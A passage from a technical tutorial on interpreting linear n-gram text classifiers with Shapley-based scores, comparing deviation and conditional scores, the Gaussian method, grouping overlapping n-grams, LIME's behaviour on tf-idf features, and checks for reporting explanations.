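| not | −0.148 | +0.017 | −0.327 | −0.458 |
| good | −0.005 | +0.142 | −0.113 | +0.024 |
| not good | −0.148 | +0.142 | −1.160 | −1.166 |
| Deviation score | −0.30 | +0.30 | −1.60 | −1.60 |

"Not" loses half of its own score to the bigram, because knowing that either "not" or "not good" is present is enough to know that "not" is present. It also gets −0.327 from the bigram's large negative weight, so its score becomes more negative.

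"Good" loses almost half of its score in the same way. It also gets −0.113 from the bigram "not good", because the bigram appears in two of the seven reviews with "good", compared with two of the ten reviews overall. Together these changes cancel nearly all of its +0.30.

The bigram passes 0.44 of its 1.60 to its two words. What it receives from them, −0.148 and +0.142, almost cancels out.

For any linear model, then, conditional scores are deviation scores redistributed among related terms, including terms absent from the text. For the review "good value", the deviation scores of "not", "good" and "not good" are +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4, and the conditional scores are +0.38, +0.27 and +0.25. The top term changes from "not good" to "not", neither of which appears in the review.

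### The Gaussian method

Counting matches stops working when there are many features, because soon no other document matches. The 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues avoids counting by treating the features as if they followed a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. The means of the unknown features R, given the known features S, are then

E[x_R | x_S] = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how each pair of features varies together. Σ_SS is the part for pairs of known features, and Σ_RS is the part that links unknown features to known ones. The formula is the same as a linear regression that predicts each unknown feature from the known ones. A linear model needs only these means, so simulating documents is unnecessary.

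The sum over all subsets remains, but Chen and colleagues reduce the work by noticing that the expensive part doesn't depend on the document. They write the scores as one matrix applied to the means plus another applied to the document's values. Both matrices are averages over the orders in which features can become known. The two are equal apart from their sign, so with the weights multiplied in, the result simplifies to

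φ = T (x − μ)

If the features are uncorrelated, T has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula gives the deviation scores. In the ten-document example, T is:

| Score of | × (not − 0.4) | × (good − 0.7) | × (not good − 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −0.993 | 0.001 | 0.217 |
| good | 0.048 | 0.725 | −0.233 |
| not good | 0.445 | 0.274 | −1.983 |

Each column adds up to one of the model's weights. For the review "not good", the three deviations are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8, and the scores are −0.422, +0.060 and −1.237.

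These scores are close to the exact conditional scores, and the whole difference comes from one of the eight values of v. When "not" and "good" are both known to be present, the formula gives 0.56 for "not good", but the bigram appears in two out of three such reviews. Because the bigram's weight is −2, this error makes v −0.62 instead of −0.833. The difference of 0.213 enters the scores of "not" and "good" with a weight of 1/6 and the bigram's score with a weight of −1/3, so the scores shift by +0.036, +0.036 and −0.071.

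A regression without an interaction term can't capture the fact that the bigram "not good" requires both words. It adds 0.48 to its prediction when "not" is present and 0.24 when "good" is present, regardless of the other word. For "not cheap", which lacks "good", it predicts a bigram value of 0.32. For "slow service", which has neither word, it predicts −0.16.

With three features we can average over all six orders. With many more features there are far too many orders, so the method averages over a random sample of them. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* describes this as a one-time calculation, after which explaining any number of documents takes only a matrix multiplication. In an older copy of the source code, SHAP draws 1,000 orders by default, even when there are only six. In our example, this sampling would typically shift the score of "not"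 by about 0.01.

When features have perfectly correlated columns, the same code averages their values, adds their weights, scores the group as one feature and divides the result equally among them. In the "hong kong" example, an L1 penalty left the phrase with a deviation score of 1.47 and its two words with 0. This method gives each of the three terms 0.49, provided the group isn't correlated with other terms. The scores would be the same if training had put the whole weight on "kong".

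### Why it doesn't work for a vocabulary

The error on "not good" was modest because the words in that example are common. The error grows as the data becomes sparser. Suppose two words each occur in 1% of documents, both occur in 0.1%, and half of the documents with both contain them as a bigram. Given both words, the true probability of the bigram is 50%, but the Gaussian formula gives 9%. The software paper for *shapr* (2025), an R and Python package for conditional Shapley values, recommends the Gaussian approach for "well-behaved unimodal data". Columns that are 99% zeros fit that description poorly.

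Counting matches doesn't help with tf-idf. Scaling each document to length 1 makes almost every nonzero value unique to its document, so usually only the document itself matches on the value of any term it contains. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that when every feature value is unique, the first feature to become known gets the entire difference from the average output, so all features get equal scores. In sparse text, many documents still match on absent terms, but the terms that are present all get the same score, whatever their weights. If the document isn't in the background data, there may be no matching documents to average.

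Sundararajan and Najmi instead tried averaging over patients with similar values in a data set of 442 people with diabetes. They counted two values as similar if the difference was below a limit, either 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. The scores depended on the limit, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose one.

The formula also needs the inverse of Σ_SS, which doesn't exist if one known feature is an exact linear combination of others. Overlapping n-grams are nearly or exactly linearly dependent. A sample covariance matrix estimated from 20,000 reviews has no inverse if it covers more than 19,999 features, and a vocabulary with bigrams easily exceeds that. With that many known features, a regression can reproduce any other term perfectly in the background data just by fitting chance patterns.

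The older code adds 0.000001 to each feature's variance when the covariance matrix is close to singular, meaning that it almost has no inverse. A term with a tf-idf value of 0.1 in ten of 20,000 reviews has a variance of only 0.000005, so the correction raises it by a fifth. Since version 0.52.0, SHAP warns the user when the matrix is singular.

Even if the method accepted sparse input, the covariance matrix would be dense. For 500,000 n-grams it would take up 2 terabytes.

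Chen and colleagues needed six hours on a 2018 MacBook Pro to estimate the matrices for 1,000 genes with 1,000 sampled orders. The loop in the older code shows how the running time grows with the number of features, M. The step that adds the jth feature multiplies an M × j matrix by a j × j matrix twice, which takes about 2Mj² multiplications. Over all M steps, this comes to about (2/3)M⁴ for each order. For the gene data, that makes 670 trillion multiplications in six hours, or about 31 billion a second, which is a believable speed for a laptop.

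Extrapolated from this single timing, the running time for the 16,416 words of the IMDB example would be about 73,000 times as long, or 50 years. Multiplying by the weights first would make the code much faster, since it would replace the large matrix products with ones that need far less computation and reduce the growth in running time to about M³. But faster code would still rely on a normal distribution and on a covariance matrix that can't be inverted.

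### The 2020 experiments

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of score on linear models. They started with a simulation of three features that have weights of 1, 2 and 3 and are each one unit above their means. If the second and third features have a correlation of ρ, the formula gives conditional scores of 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.9, these are 1, 2.45 and 2.55, so the two correlated features get nearly the same credit despite their different weights.

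In 20 repeated estimates for each pattern of correlation, stronger correlation slowed convergence because the order in which features become known then matters more. At a correlation of 0.9, the second feature adds 4.7 when it becomes known before the third and 0.2 when it becomes known after. With independent features, every order gives the same result, so a single order is enough.

Their next test used health survey data on 25,535 people in the United States. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index wasn't in the model, so its interventional score was zero. When they added it to the list of features to explain, it received a nonzero conditional score, and the other features' scores shrank.

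The list of candidate features therefore affects every conditional score, even if the model ignores some of those features. For a text classifier with an L1 penalty, an analyst would have to decide whether to include the thousands of terms with a weight of zero, although this choice does not affect deviation scores.

The loan experiment was bound to favor interventional scores because it reset features to their means one at a time. A test that replaced a feature together with all the features correlated with it could have given a different result.

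The gene experiment is closer to a neutral test, because the researchers knew which 40 of the 1,000 genes determined the simulated drug response. For the model with an L1 penalty, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking at each position in the list.

Conditional scores do better here because they share credit among correlated genes, which brings back genes that the L1 penalty dropped. Sharing can also raise the scores of genes that have no effect and are only correlated with one that does, so the advantage depends on which genes are in each group. The elastic net model with interventional scores did about as well and took seconds instead of hours to train. For someone compiling a list of spam vocabulary, changing the penalty is easier than computing conditional scores.

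### What the dispute is about

Janzing and colleagues base their case for interventional scores on causality. They distinguish an object's true features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output, and we can change one without changing the rest, so we don't need to know how the features influence each other in the world. The interventional v(S) is the average output after we set some inputs by hand. They wrote partly to discourage others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional average.

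The argument holds for an n-gram classifier, since we can put a 1 in the column for "not good" and a 0 in the column for "not", even though no text could produce that row. But it only justifies a statement about columns in a table, which may or may not be useful to someone who thinks about texts.

Aas and colleagues instead take the conditional average as the correct v(S). In one of their simulations, a linear model has three normally distributed features, with the same correlation between each pair, varied from 0 to 0.98. They measured how far each method's scores were from the true conditional values over 1,000 test cases. When the correlation exceeded 0.05, all their new estimators were closer to the true values than the interventional method.

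This experiment can't settle the dispute either, because it uses the conditional value as the standard. It does show how soon the two kinds of score start to differ. The difference can be large in practice too. In a mortgage default model with 28 features, the same group of features lowered a customer's predicted risk the most according to the interventional scores and raised it the most according to the new estimates.

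Much of the disagreement concerns features that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi require such features to get a score of zero, a property they call Dummy. (The Shapley property of the same name concerns players who add nothing to v, and conditional scores do satisfy it.) In their diabetes model, seven of the ten features had zero weight, but all seven got nonzero conditional scores. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

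Chen and colleagues see the same behavior as useful, because conditional scores can reveal when a model depends on a forbidden feature indirectly, through other features correlated with it. Both points are right. If an employer removes "women's" from the vocabulary of a classifier for job applications, a nonzero conditional score for that word means that its presence helps to predict the output. It doesn't show that the model uses the word. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

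Another argument for conditional scores is that they depend only on what the model does with data that can occur. Two models that give the same output for every document get the same conditional scores, even if their deviation scores differ, as in the "hong kong" example. Frye and co-authors object to the interventional rule because it evaluates the model on impossible data points.

However, conditional scores depend more heavily on the background data. A new background changes the scores through the correlations as well as the means, so even the difference between two documents' scores can change, which never happens with deviation scores. Because the weights stay the same, an analyst may find it hard to explain why a word's importance has changed.

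*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* concludes that neither version measures importance in the way people want, and advises against Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. A linear model looks like one of those settings, because a reader can understand the deviation score without knowing game theory, though the conditional score has no equally short description.

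In their 2022 survey of algorithms, Chen and colleagues reply that the two versions reflect a difficulty every method faces when features are correlated. In regression, for example, very different weights can fit correlated data equally well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly argues that it is a mistake to ask which of two methods is correct without saying which properties the scores should have.

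### Newer methods for dependent features

Two papers from 2026 differ on which version is usual. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that widely used software now defaults to the interventional version.

Most of the new work tries to estimate conditional averages faster or more accurately. In *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, Aanes (2025) fits a linear regression to the model's predictions for every subset of features, all at once. In one case, fitting more than two million regressions took minutes. Two million subsets come from only 21 features, though, and each further feature doubles the number. When the model is linear, these regressions also give the same values as the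 Gaussian formula, so in the ten-document example they would repeat its error on "not good".

Frye and co-authors proposed a more flexible approach, which the 2022 survey describes as one of the more promising. They train a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the first model's output from inputs with some features hidden at random. The surrogate learns the conditional average directly and can learn that a bigram is present only if both of its words are. But the surrogate is usually a neural network, and its estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true conditional averages. Most people choose a linear classifier because it is easy to interpret, so they would gain little by explaining it with a neural network.

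The tabular foundation models in the 2026 paper are networks pretrained on many tables that can predict one column from others without new training. They too have to estimate an average for each subset of features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* derives confidence intervals for a feature's conditional importance over a whole data set, which existing packages such as *shapr* don't provide.

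Other methods use causal knowledge. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over the orders that fit a causal structure. N-grams have a natural order, because a phrase can't exist before its words. If we allow only the two orders in which "not" and "good" both come before "not good", the conditional scores become −0.949, +0.015 and −0.667. The bigram then gets credit only for what it adds once we know that both words are present. Deviation scores don't change, because they are the same in every order.

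*cc-Shapley* (2026) warns that conditioning can create misleading associations. Two unrelated causes of the same effect become correlated when we look only at cases where the effect occurred. The method therefore sets the other features by intervention instead of conditioning on them. This requires a causal diagram of the features, which nobody has for a vocabulary of n-grams.

### Choosing by the question

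Here are four questions that someone might ask about the word "not" in the review "not good", with the number that answers each.

| Question | What to compute | Answer for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model use this input, compared with its average value? | Deviation score | −0.30 |
| How much does the expected output change when we learn that a review contains this word? | Mean output of reviews with the word, minus the mean of all reviews | −0.85 |
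| What is this word's share if related terms divide the credit? | Conditional score | −0.46 |
| What happens if the writer deletes the word? | Output for the edited text, minus the original output | +2.5 |

The deviation score is useful for debugging, checking the classifier's arithmetic and comparing documents. It is also the only one of the four scores that is both exact for a full vocabulary and guaranteed to add up to the prediction.

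The second quantity, the conditional contribution of a word that becomes known first, deserves more use. It needs no covariance matrix, sampled orders or assumption about distributions. We only have to average the classifier's outputs over the documents that contain the word. This also works for words outside the vocabulary, so it can show whether the outputs vary with a word removed for fairness. However, the values for different words overlap and don't add up to the prediction.

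Conditional scores are practical to compute for up to about 20 features, such as topic scores or hand-made features like those in Jurafsky and Martin's example. An analyst can then compare them with the scores that assume independence, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does with the linear explainer on four prediction tasks from US census data. If the two scores for a feature differ widely, much of its credit depends on its relations to other features.

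For a rare term, even the simple average is uncertain. If outputs have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, the mean over ten reviews has a standard error of about 0.47, so a difference of 0.5 from the overall mean could easily be due to chance.

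## Grouping n-grams and scoring words instead

We can't compute conditional scores for a full vocabulary, but two simpler calculations that don't need a covariance matrix deal with much of the trouble overlapping n-grams cause. One adds up the deviation scores of related terms. The other scores the words of the text instead of the columns of the table.

### Why deviation scores can be added up

Suppose we treat a group G of features as a single player, so that all its features become known at once. Under the interventional rule, the terms for all other features in v stay the same when G joins. For any set S of features outside G,

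v(S ∪ G) − v(S) = Σ_{i in G} w_i (x_i − μ_i)

The right-hand side doesn't contain S, so the group adds the same amount regardless of which features are already present. That amount is the group's Shapley value, and it equals the sum of the members' deviation scores. This holds for any grouping, however strongly the features depend on one another. In the review "not good", for example, "not" and the bigram together score −0.30 − 1.60 = −1.90.

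Conditional scores don't add up this way. The identical columns "hong", "kong" and "hong kong" share their 1.47 equally, at 0.49 each, so "hong" and "kong" together get 0.98. If we merge those two into one player, it splits the 1.47 equally with "hong kong" and gets only 0.735.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prove that the two calculations agree for conditional scores if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are independent. A linear model always meets the first condition. In their simulations with ten normally distributed features, the gap for a linear model grew as the correlation between features rose from 0 to 0.9. They see no reason to prefer the sum, because it isn't a proper Shapley value and takes longer to compute, but neither objection applies to deviation scores.

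Papers on tree-based models also warn against adding scores. A categorical feature such as occupation often enters a model as several yes-or-no columns, and people add the columns' scores to get a total for occupation. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls this practice "generally not justified and false", and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls it a common misconception, even for interventional scores.

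When features from different groups interact in a model, the sum of a group's feature scores can differ from the score the group would get as a single player. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when three features are all present, and 0 otherwise. Each feature gets 1/3 when measured from zero, so the scores of any two add up to 2/3, but those two grouped as a single player would get 1/2.

The 2023 paper's remedy is the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value that uses only orders in which the members of a group join consecutively. The shap library offers it through a setting that clusters the features. For a linear model, this setting does not change interventional scores, because a feature adds the same amount in every order.

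### Choosing the groups

The sum is exact for any grouping, so the mathematics doesn't help us choose one. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by type or by dependence, and say there is "no gold standard". The review "not good" shows how much the choice matters:

| Grouping | Scores |
|---|---|
| Every term separate | not −0.30, good +0.30, not good −1.60 |
| Bigram grouped with "not" | not −1.90, good +0.30 |
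| Bigram grouped with "good" | not −0.30, good −1.30 |
| All three together | −1.60 |

"Good" counts for or against the review depending on which word we group the bigram with. Putting the bigram in both groups would count its −1.60 twice. We could instead add half of its score to each word's own score, which gives −1.10 for "not" and −0.50 for "good" and keeps the total at −1.60.

Grouping by stem is less controversial. "Refund", "refunds" and "refunded" rarely need separate lines in an explanation, and neither do the 24 character n-grams of "excellent". But a crude stemmer may wrongly group "universe" with "university".

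Clustering features by a measure of dependence seems more objective. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) recommends a measure based on mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships. In its example, seven variables form three independent groups. Clustering by mutual information recovered all three groups, while clustering by correlation found only one related pair and left the other five variables ungrouped.

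Mutual information doesn't help much in grouping nested n-grams. If "not" occurs in half of all reviews and "not good" in 1%, the two features share only 0.01 bits of information, while two copies of "not" would share 1 bit. A program that clusters features by mutual information would put "not" and "not good" in different groups. A rule that groups n-grams with a word in common would put them together, and it doesn't need any data.

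Large groups also tend to rank higher than small ones. Suppose a job application contains 20 terms that suggest the applicant is a woman, and a classifier gives each a score of −0.05. None of the terms would appear in a list of the top ten, but the group's total of −1.0 might rank first. But a group that mixes positive and negative scores can look unimportant because the scores cancel.

Someone could manipulate SHAP scores by changing how features are represented. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a classifier fixed and changed only how the data represented age and race. Replacing exact ages with ranges moved age by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

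The effect isn't always so large. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that replacing exact ages with ranges barely changed the rankings for a random forest that predicts income. For LIME, rerunning the method changed the ranking more than switching to ranges did.

Both experiments changed the values that the classifier received. Adding up scores after they have been computed is safer because it doesn't change the model, the input or the total. A sum can still hide an individual term's score, so it is best to choose the grouping rule before looking at the scores and to keep the ungrouped list.

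To rank groups over many documents, we have to add the signed scores within each document before taking absolute values. In the ten-document example, the mean absolute score of "good" and "not good" as a group is 0.70. Adding their separate mean absolute scores, 0.42 and 0.64, gives 1.06, which is too high because the two scores cancel in some reviews.

ELI5, a Python library for inspecting classifiers, includes a group sum in its text explanations. For a newsgroup post and the class "atheism", one line shows that the highlighted text contributes +1.743 in total. The classifier's score for that class is −8.709, so the intercept and anything else outside the highlighted text must contribute about −10.45.

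### Making the words the players

Splitting the bigram's score in half, which looked arbitrary, is what we get if the players are words instead of features. Let v(S) be the classifier's output when we keep the words in S and replace every occurrence of the others with a placeholder. The placeholder isn't in the vocabulary, and it keeps the remaining words from forming new n-grams by holding their places apart. The reference is the text with every word replaced, which is equivalent to an empty text for the classifier.

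With unscaled presence features, an n-gram contributes its weight if all its words remain, and otherwise nothing:

v(S) = b + Σ_g w_g × [1 if S contains every word of g, else 0]

Here g runs over the n-grams that occur in the text and have a column. By linearity, we can divide up each n-gram's weight separately and add the results. An n-gram with k distinct words contributes when the last of its words joins. Each of the k words is last in the same number of orders, so each gets w_g/k, and words outside the n-gram get nothing. The score of a word u is therefore

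φ_u = Σ_{g containing u} w_g / k_g

where k_g is the number of distinct words in g. No sum over subsets remains, so this is as quick to compute as the deviation scores.

For "not good", the word "not" gets −0.5 − 2/2 = −1.5 and "good" gets 1 − 2/2 = 0. To check this, note that the model outputs 0 with neither word, −0.5 with "not" alone, 1 with "good" alone and −1.5 with both. "Not" contributes −0.5 if it is added first and −2.5 if it is added second, which averages to −1.5. "Good" contributes 1 if it is added first and −1 if it is added second, which averages to 0.

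The zero for "good" is an average of two opposite effects, so it doesn't mean the word is irrelevant. Deleting "good" from the review would raise the output from −1.5 to −0.5.

For counts, the same proof works with each weight multiplied by the n-gram's count. If every occurrence of a word is a separate player, the occurrences share the weight of a presence feature. For example, if a review uses "good" twice and has no relevant bigrams, each use gets half of the weight.

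The placeholder matters because deleting a word can create a new bigram. With the same weights, "not very good" has an output of 0.5, since it contains "not" and "good" but not the bigram "not good". If we delete "very", the text becomes "not good" and the output falls to −1.5.

| Rule for removed words | not | very | good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | −0.50 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
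| Deletion | −0.83 | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.50 |

Deletion gives "very" a positive score, although it has no column, because "very" keeps the other two words apart. The score correctly describes the effect of editing the text, but it would puzzle a reader who looks up the weight of "very".

The `mask_token` setting in SHAP's text masker controls the placeholder. With scikit-learn's default tokenizer, "..." doesn't work because the tokenizer discards punctuation, which leaves the words on either side adjacent. A made-up word of two or more letters works.

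### What scaling does to a deletion

The equal-sharing formula no longer holds once we scale each document's vector to length 1. If all three terms have the same idf, each has the value 1/√3 = 0.577 in the document "not good", and the output is −1.5 × 0.577 = −0.866.

If we set the two features that contain "not" to zero and leave "good" at 0.577, the output is 0.577. If we instead delete "not" from the text and rerun the whole pipeline, "good" is the only term left. Its value rises to 1, and so does the output. The deletion therefore raises the output by 1.866, although the features containing "not" contributed only −1.443.

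The classifier is linear in its features, but the features aren't linear in the words. Deviation scores are exact for the step from features to output, and they don't predict the effect of an edit exactly. If the deleted features make up a share h of the vector's squared length, and no new n-grams form, the output after the deletion is

b + (z − b − c) / √(1 − h)

where z is the original output and c is the sum of w_i x_i over the deleted features. In the example, h is 2/3 and c is −1.443, so the formula gives 0.577 × √3 = 1.

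Scaling also changes the scores of the words:

| Method for "not good" | not | good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled, words as players | −1.500 | 0 | −1.500 |
| Scaled, each feature's w_i x_i split equally | −0.866 | 0 | −0.866 |
| Scaled, words as players | −1.183 | +0.317 | −0.866 |

"Good" now has a positive score, because on its own it would fill the whole vector and push the output up to 1.

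Even a word with a weight of zero can get a score. Suppose "service" is in the vocabulary with a weight of 0, and the bigram "good service" isn't in the vocabulary. The text "good service" then has an output of 0.707, and deleting "service" raises it to 1. With the words as players, "service" scores −0.146 because its presence lowers the feature value of "good".

Such effects shrink in longer texts but don't vanish. A review of 100 different words has 199 unigrams and bigrams, and a word in the middle belongs to three of them. With equal idf, deleting it increases all other values by about 0.8%. If the other terms contribute 3 in total, this scaling alone raises the output by 0.023, compared with the 0.071 that a single term with a weight of 1 contributes. To find out what an edit does, it is therefore better to make the edit and run the classifier again, which takes almost no time with a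 linear model.

### LIME on tf-idf classifiers

LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text, also works by deleting words. In the version described in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022), LIME picks at random how many distinct words to remove from each copy, picks the words, and deletes every occurrence of them. It leaves no placeholder, so deleting "very" from "not very good" creates the bigram "not good".

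In Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis, the factor of 1.36 in the formula for single-word features comes from rescaling vectors to length 1 after LIME deletes words. In copies that keep a given word, LIME deletes a third of the words on average, and a vector with two-thirds of its squared length left must be multiplied by √(3/2) = 1.22 to return to length 1. In copies that keep two given words, LIME deletes a quarter on average, and the multiplier is √(4/3) = 1.15. The regression combines these as 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 = 1.36.

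This calculation averages the share of deleted words, but it should average the stretching factor itself. For long documents the correct averages are 4/3 and 6/5, which would make the result 1.6 if all copies counted equally. By default, LIME gives more weight to copies with few deletions, where the stretching is milder, and this lowers the result to about 1.3. The errors from averaging the share and from ignoring the weights therefore nearly cancel, which helps to explain why 1.36 matched the runs with default settings.

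Mardaoui and Garreau also prove that if an output is 1 only when several particular words are all present, LIME gives those words equal coefficients. A bigram's presence feature behaves this way if deletions don't create new bigrams. For a phrase of p words, each word's share of the feature's weight is approximately 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)), assuming a long document and equally weighted copies. Each word in a bigram therefore gets half the weight, as with Shapley values, but each word in a three-word phrase gets 0.3 rather than the Shapley share of a third.

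With LIME's default weighting, each word in a bigram gets about 0.63 of the bigram's weight. In a long review containing "not good", "not" would score about −1.8 and "good" about −0.3, instead of −1.5 and 0. LIME's scores don't have to add up to the output, so checking their sum wouldn't reveal the difference.

One test of the theory used a rule that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". Across 100 runs on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, these three words had high coefficients, with "food" the highest, and the other words had coefficients near zero.

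Checking SHAP scores with LIME requires caution for two reasons. First, LIME normally explains a probability, while the result for linear models applies to the weighted sum. Second, the setting that controls how much more weight LIME gives to lightly edited copies can change a coefficient's sign. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, "came" had a negative coefficient at one setting and a positive one at larger settings, including the default. They know of no principled way to choose the setting.

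### Replacing words and phrases

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) score words and phrases in financial texts by substituting neutral wording. In a sentence about this quarter's strong earnings, they drop "strong" and change "earnings" to "financial statement". FinBERT, a language model for financial sentiment, rates the original sentence at 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the neutral version at −0.04. "Strong" gets 0.95 of the difference and "earnings" 0.05. When "stable" replaces "strong", "stable" gets 0.57 and "earnings" 0.34, because "stable" means little until the reader knows what is stable.

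They prove several properties of such scores for any model:

- If a word never lowers the output, whatever the rest of the text, its score can't be negative.
- If one word always yields at least as high an output as another in the same place, its score is at least as high.
- If a word always changes one model's output by at least as much as another's, its score is at least as high in the first model. No similar rule holds for different words in different models.

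These results follow from a Shapley value being an average of contributions, and they apply only when the condition holds in every context. In the ten-document example, "not" lowers the output whether or not "good" is present, so its score can't be positive. "Good" raises the output when it appears alone and lowers it after "not", so the theorem doesn't determine the sign of its score.

Chen and Guo conclude that the scores agree with financial knowledge. The theorems support the narrower claim that the scores reflect regularities in the model's behavior. If the model has learned something false about the word "stable", the scores will reflect that too.

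A word's effect on a classification can depend heavily on its context. For example, a language model gives a company described as "a leading marketplace" a 24% probability of being in the technology sector. Adding "AI" raises this to 82%, adding "lending" lowers it to 5%, and adding both gives 56%. The scores are 0.55 for "AI" and −0.22 for "lending". An n-gram classifier's bigrams can produce similar interactions, and a substitute phrase can also form bigrams with the words around it.

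For long documents, Chen and Guo treat each section as a single player. They had GPT-5.2 rate the risks that Silicon Valley Bank described in its last annual report before it collapsed in 2023. The average rating was 10 out of 10. Of the six sections, credit risks accounted for 4.04 points and market and liquidity risks for 2.75. Six sections form only 64 combinations, so the calculation is manageable even with a large model.

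We could also score sections for an n-gram classifier, but adding up word scores doesn't always give the section scores. Suppose "risk" occurs twice in one section and once in another, and the classifier uses only whether the word is present. Treating each occurrence as a player gives the first section two-thirds of the word's weight, while treating each section as a player gives each half.

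## Checking and reporting an explanation

Six checks cover most problems with deviation scores. We run them in order of increasing effort, starting with the arithmetic, because a mistake there makes the later results meaningless.

### Checking the arithmetic

We first add each document's scores to the base value and compare the total with the model's log-odds. If they differ, the pattern of the gaps usually shows the cause. In the ten-document example, a total 0.1 too low for every document means that someone used the intercept as the base value. A total 0.1 too high for every document means that someone computed the scores relative to an empty document but used the average output as the base value.

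Gaps that vary between documents have other causes, such as comparing with probabilities or leaving out the absent terms.

Next, we compute w(x − μ) by hand for a common term, a rare term and a term that the document lacks, using means from the full background data. If the library's score is different, we divide the difference by the weight to get the error in the library's mean. An error of a few hundredths for a common word suggests that the library used its default sample of 100 rows. If the error is as large as the mean itself, the library used zero in place of the mean. If the library's scores look nothing like the hand-calculated ones, the weights and the columns usually come from different vocabularies.

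### Checking that the ranking is stable

The third check is to repeat the ranking with another sample of background documents. In "good value", the absent bigram "not good" (+0.40) ranks above "good" (+0.30). If we resample ten reviews from the original ten, with replacement, and recompute the means, "good" ranks above the bigram in about a third of the samples. With 20,000 reviews in the same proportions, the difference of 0.10 would have a standard error of 0.007, so the order would hold.

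*MCIR* (2026) uses two measures to compare rankings. One is based on Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of features are in the same order in both rankings. The other is the Jaccard index of the top features, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-ten lists with eight terms in common have a Jaccard index of 8/12, or 0.67. For n-grams, comparing the top features is the better test, because most of the vocabulary consists of absent terms with tiny scores, whose order changes easily and is unimportant.

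In the fourth check, we refit the model on resampled training documents and record each term's sign and rank. We keep the vocabulary and idf factors fixed so that the columns match. Changing the random seed is not a substitute, because logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one best solution for a given data set.

Rare terms are the most likely to fail this check. A term that occurs in 10 of 20,000 reviews will usually occur in between 4 and 16 of the reviews in a resample of the same size. If the sign of a term's weight flips from one resample to the next, the weight depends on a few documents or mostly cancels the weight of an overlapping n-gram.

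Sometimes one correlated term replaces another in the explanation while their combined effect stays the same, especially under an L1 penalty. For two data sets, *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) handles this by clustering features whose absolute correlation exceeds 0.7. It counts two classifiers as agreeing if their top features are in the same cluster. This method would still miss many nested n-grams, so for text it is better to compare the summed scores of terms that share a word.

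This check is necessary even when a model is accurate. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compared feature rankings across similarly accurate models for scene understanding. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for full agreement, the average was 0.32 for one type of model and 0.07 for graph neural networks. Linear text models have fewer ways to differ, but still many, because their n-grams overlap.

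### Checking edits and replacements

The fifth check edits the text and runs the whole classifier again. A single edited document can mislead, as we can see by deleting "good" from each review that contains it:

| Review | Score of "good" | Output | Output after deletion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good value" | +0.30 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| "not good" | +0.30 | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| "good but not cheap" | +0.30 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

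The score is the same in all three reviews, but deleting the word raises the output in one and lowers it in the others. The second row is the counterexample to the claim that "good" makes a review look more positive.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing this kind of variation to the reader. Its card for a medical model plots the SHAP values of similar patients, along with the smallest and largest changes in the prediction when only a patient's age changes. If the range is wide, the reader knows not to infer the effect of age from the plot.

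They also point out that the plot matches the change in prediction exactly when the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of functions that each use one feature. A linear classifier is additive in its n-grams but not in the words of the text, so it is worth reporting the range for deletions, which is −1 to +1 for "good".

The last check is to remove the phrase's column and retrain. If we drop "not good" from the ten-document example and fit the old outputs by least squares using only "not" and "good", the weight of "not" goes from −0.5 to −1.46 and that of "good" from 1 to 0.52. The new weights account for part of the bigram's effect, but not all of it. "Not good" and "good but not cheap" now both get −0.62 because they contain the same two words, while their original outputs were −1.5 and 0.5.

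If the outputs hardly change after retraining without the phrase, other terms have replaced it, and its high rank doesn't mean the phrase was necessary. If they change a lot, the phrase carried information that the remaining terms lack. Neither result makes the original score wrong, since retraining produces a different model. Removing the phrase and closely related terms together is also useful, because if only "hong kong" is removed, "hong" and "kong" can replace it.

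### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who reports that "refund" has a high score for spam may mean any of three things:

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The model uses this phrase | The two arithmetic checks, and edits to the text |
| The classes differ in this phrase | Counts of the phrase in each class; refitting on resampled documents shows whether it reliably helps prediction alongside the other terms |
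| The phrase causes the label | None of the six checks |

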